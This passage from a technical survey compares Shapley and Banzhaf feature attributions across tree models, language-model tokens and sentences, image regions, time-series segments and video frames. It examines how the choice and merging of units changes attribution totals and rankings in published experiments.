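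### Shapley and Banzhaf rankings

It would matter little that only the Banzhaf value is 2-efficient if Shapley and Banzhaf values were nearly the same in practice. Karczmarz and colleagues compared the two in 2021 on four datasets, with two kinds of tree-based model for each. When a feature is missing from a coalition, they follow both branches at each split on that feature and weight them by the number of training cases in each. The table shows the average number of swaps needed to turn the Shapley order of the top ten features for one prediction into the Banzhaf order.

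| Dataset | Columns | Boosted trees: maximum depth | Boosted trees: swaps | Single tree: maximum depth | Single tree: swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 13 | 6 | 1.05 | 10 | 1.73 |
| Health survey | 79 | 4 | 0.34 | 40 | 4.33 |
| Health insurance | 14 | 4 | 0.73 | 60 | 6.79 |
| Flight delays | 647 | 10 | 3.08 | 100 | 6.39 |

They also ranked features by average absolute attribution over a whole dataset. For the boosted trees, the two values gave the same order for the top 20 features on every dataset except flight delays, where the orders differed slightly. Two of the three matching datasets have fewer than 20 columns, so the agreement covers all of their features.

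Tree depth probably explains much of the pattern. In this game, a tree with at most four splits on any path from root to leaf can't produce an interaction among more than four features, and neither can a sum of such trees. The Shapley and Banzhaf values agree on interactions between two features, so for these models they can differ only over interactions among three or four. Deeper trees allow larger interactions, which the two values divide very differently. The single deep tree needed more swaps than the boosted trees on all four datasets, although the models also differ in other ways.

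Averaging over a dataset can also hide differences between Shapley and Banzhaf values. Karczmarz and colleagues prove that the two have exactly the same average absolute value if all features are yes-or-no, all combinations are equally common, and each feature always pushes the output in the same direction. The model that requires conditions A, B and C is an example. If missing conditions are filled in at random, each condition has a Shapley value of 7/24 and a Banzhaf value of 9/32 for the input where all three hold. The average absolute value over all eight inputs is 1/8 for both.

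Shapley and Banzhaf values can rank columns identically for every prediction and still give a group different totals. In the earlier loan model with income and nine necessary document columns, all ten columns tie under either rule. Yet the document's total is 9/10 under Shapley and less than 0.02 under Banzhaf, because the small difference for each column adds up over the nine.

This matters for the flight data, which have 647 columns because Karczmarz and colleagues gave every airline, origin, destination and cancellation code its own column. Someone who wants to know whether the airline matters more than the origin needs to compare the totals for those two features rather than single columns.

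Liu, Witter and colleagues (2024) improved the estimation of Banzhaf values in *Kernel Banzhaf* by fitting the best linear approximation to v on a sample of random coalitions and their complements. They tested the method on eight datasets with 8 to 241 features, using 20 coalitions per feature. On a diabetes dataset, its typical error was about 2% of the size of the exact attributions, compared with 13% and 19% for two earlier sampling methods (the square roots of median relative squared errors of 0.0006, 0.0173 and 0.0368). It was also the best at recovering the order of the top fifth of features, especially on larger datasets.

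Liu and colleagues compare estimated Banzhaf values with exact ones, so their results don't show whether Shapley values would rank the features differently. The results do matter for measuring merging effects in a large model, because with errors of 13%, the sum of the estimates for two features could differ greatly from the estimate for the merged feature, even though the exact values satisfy 2-efficiency.

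*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) applies five efficient and symmetric rules, including the Shapley value, to census data to find which features explain differences between a classifier's results for men and women. (Its "group-Shapley" values concern groups of people, not features.) All five rules detected a gap. Under most of them, age and working hours put women at a disadvantage, and marital status put men at a disadvantage. Where the rules disagree, the paper takes a majority vote. But no efficient rule is 2-efficient, so a majority among the five is no evidence that a feature's total would stay the same if someone merged or split its columns.

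### Tokens, words and sentences

An experiment comes closer to Lehrer's setting if it changes only the units and keeps the model and input fixed. For text, tokens and sentences are obvious units, because a language model processes tokens (words or pieces of words) while readers usually care about sentences.

*TokenShapley* (2025) attributes a language model's response to the tokens of the text supplied with the question. It treats these tokens like training examples and values them by how much they help to predict each response token. To score a whole sentence, it first adds up each source token's values over all the response tokens. Additivity justifies this step, because each response token defines its own game with the same players. It then adds up the values of all the tokens in the source sentence. None of the axioms covers this second step, which combines players, so the sentence score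 is a summed Shapley value.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) adapts this method to separate the passages that shaped a response from those that had little influence because the model could already answer without them. It sets negative token values to zero before adding them up, which makes the score depend on the tokenisation even when tokens don't interact. A passage whose two tokens have values of 0.4 and −0.3 scores 0.4. If the tokeniser had joined them into one token, the token's value and the passage's score would both be 0.1. Banzhaf values wouldn't prevent this, because the change comes from discarding the negative value.

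The next step also depends on the units. The method counts a passage as influential if it has at least 1/k of the total score, where k is the number of passages. With four passages, one that has a fifth of the total is below this threshold. If someone splits two of the others in half, there are six passages, and a fifth is enough.

*Tokengeist* (2026) compares words and sentences as units for tracing an AI agent's output back to earlier parts of a conversation. Using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct throughout, the experiment traces 62 outputs from ten conversations in one benchmark and 60 from ten in another. None of the three attribution methods tested uses Shapley values. Two of them gave their best results with sentences on both benchmarks, while the third, AttnTrace, did better with words. On the second benchmark, using words raised the share of true sources found by AttnTrace's recursive version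 by 0.28, but the many extra model runs made this impractical for long conversations.

One of the methods that worked better with sentences uses attention weights, which measure how strongly the model links one token to another. These weights are often high on punctuation and other uninformative tokens, and scoring a whole sentence as one unit averages out these high values. So which unit works better depends on the errors the method makes. The experiment scores each unit directly and checks whether the method found the right sources, so it doesn't test whether the scores of the words add up to the score of the sentence.

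*SCAR* (2025) applies Shapley values directly to larger units of text, dividing the reward for a generated response among its parts to train language models more efficiently. It tests three unit sizes, including grammatical phrases and sentences, and approximates the attributions with Owen values. It treats unit size as a setting to adjust to the task, since smaller units give finer credit but require more computation. By the formula for the merging difference, unit size also changes how much reward a stretch of text receives whenever its parts interact with the rest of the response.

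### Image regions and time segments

Images have no natural equivalent of words, so researchers have tried many units. Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi (2026), in *MorphoSHAP*, use connected light or dark shapes as the players. They compare these shapes with other units on five image datasets and three types of neural network, explaining the same trained models with each method. The insertion test returns pixels to the image in order of importance, and a high score means that the model's confidence in its original answer rises quickly. The deletion test removes pixels in the same order, and a low score is better. The table gives the average scores for everyday photographs (ImageNet) and satellite images (EuroSAT).

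| Players | ImageNet, insertion | ImageNet, deletion | EuroSAT, insertion | EuroSAT, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regions from one brightness threshold | 0.553 | 0.406 | 0.507 | 0.492 |
| 50 patches of similar neighbouring pixels | 0.736 | 0.223 | 0.616 | 0.364 |
| Tree of rectangles | 0.847 | 0.280 | 0.683 | 0.384 |
| Tree built from the image | 0.792 | 0.175 | 0.633 | 0.330 |
| Shapes | 0.876 | 0.126 | 0.885 | 0.116 |

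The choice of unit matters, even between methods based on Shapley values. Shapes did not always perform best, since both tree-based methods had better deletion scores on galaxy images. In a study, 43 participants chose the shapes as the most interpretable explanation in 60% of trials, a tree-based method in 25%, and Grad-CAM, which highlights regions using the network's internal signals, in 15%.

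The study computes each unit's value directly, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of merging, because the two trees use Owen values and so the rule changes along with the units. The shapes can also be nested, which isn't possible in a partition of the pixels. Suppose a model recognises a bird by its beak alone, and the beak, the head and the whole bird are three nested shapes. Any one of them is enough to show the beak, so each gets 1/3. If the method hadn't detected the head as a shape, the other two would get 1/2 each. The value reported for the beak therefore depends on how many larger shapes contain it. The heatmap of Prabhakaran and colleagues doesn't have this problem in the example. It gives each pixel the sum of the values of all the shapes that contain it, so the beak's pixels get 1 in both cases.

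The size of the units often depends on the available computing power. *The Query Channel* (2026) studies how much an explanation can recover from a limited number of model runs on partly hidden images. With 800 runs, attributions can be recovered for about 60 patches but not for about 10,000 single pixels. In an experiment with 300 runs, the paper varies the number of patches and compares each patch's estimated score with the average true score of its pixels. The correlation stays high when there are well below 150 patches.

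This is one of the few designs that compare direct estimates for large units with values built up from small ones. But correlation ignores scale, so it would be just as high if every patch had twice the score that its pixels imply. The experiment therefore supports using patches to find the important areas, but it doesn't show that a patch's score matches the total for its pixels. More model runs would reduce the estimation error, but not any difference caused by merging.

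Researchers who explain time series face the same choice, since a recording can contain thousands of time points. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compares eight ways to cut a recording into segments, on five datasets and with four types of classifier. The recordings range from 150 points for a hand movement to 4,767 for the brightness of a star. In most cases the method made little difference to the quality of the explanation, and segments of equal length did at least as well as more elaborate ones. The paper concludes that the number of segments matters more than the method, although it mainly compares methods.

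Papadeas and colleagues treat segments as the players and compute each segment's Shapley value directly. Their quality tests require a score for every time point, so they try two ways of assigning one. The first gives every point the segment's full value, so a segment of 50 points with a value of 0.5 has a total of 25. The second divides the value by the number of points, which keeps the total at 0.5. Division improved the test scores in the large majority of cases, and most of all where the segments were very uneven. But the scores it assigns to single points aren't their Shapley values, which would require a game with every point as a player.

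*GroupSegment-SHAP* tests the stability of such explanations. The experiment explains one case from each of four datasets ten times, using different background data to fill in the missing features. The method's players are groups of related variables within a time segment. Its attributions stayed very similar across the ten runs on every dataset, while Kernel SHAP, the standard sampling method, was the most sensitive to the background data. This fits the earlier finding that values for groups of dependent features vary less than values for single features, but one case per dataset is a small sample.

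### Frames against words

Models that answer questions about videos receive video and text, which have very different natural units. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, treat every frame and every word as a player and estimate Shapley values from 5,000 sampled coalitions. They study six models on 50 or 60 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets.

They then measure the importance of the video, the question and the answer options in two ways, by summing the absolute Shapley values of the players in each group and by averaging them. Both measures express each group's result as a share of the total for all three. The table shows the video's share on EgoSchema, a dataset of first-person videos.

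| Model | Frames | Video's share, summed | Video's share, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenBiLM | 10 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| InternVideo | 10 | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 16 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| LLaVA-Video | 64 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| LongVA | 128 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| VideoLLaMA3 | 180 | 0.30 | 0.14 |

Both columns use the same Shapley values. For InternVideo, the video is the least important of the three groups when we add the values within each group and the most important when we average them. Averaging makes the video look more important in models that take few frames as input and less important in models that take many.

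Pollard and Wray conclude that models make too little use of video. However, neither measure is the group Shapley value, and redundant frames can make both misleading. Suppose a model needs the question and any one of 180 nearly identical frames to find the answer. As with the redundant document columns, the question gets 180/181 and all the frames together get 1/181. If the video were a single player, it would get 1/2. A low total for the frames can therefore mean either that the model ignores the video or that it needs only one frame and can use almost any of them.

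Frames with very similar content sometimes received very different values in these experiments. If the model treated such frames as interchangeable, their exact Shapley values would be equal. Either the model reacts to the frames' positions or small differences between them, or 5,000 coalitions are too few for this many players.

The study keeps the same units throughout, but another of its experiments hides whole groups at once. On EgoSchema, VideoLLaMA3 answers 70% of the questions correctly with the full input, 44% without the video, 64% without the question, 22% without the answer options and 18% with everything hidden. Accuracy falls by 26 points without the video and by 6 without the question, which suggests that the model relies much more on the video. The averaged shares, however, are 0.14 for the video and 0.40 for the question.

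The three groups form eight coalitions, and Pollard and Wray report the accuracy for five of them. Three more runs, one with only the video, one with only the question and one with only the answer options, would provide the remaining accuracies needed to compute the exact group Shapley and group Banzhaf values for accuracy on these questions.
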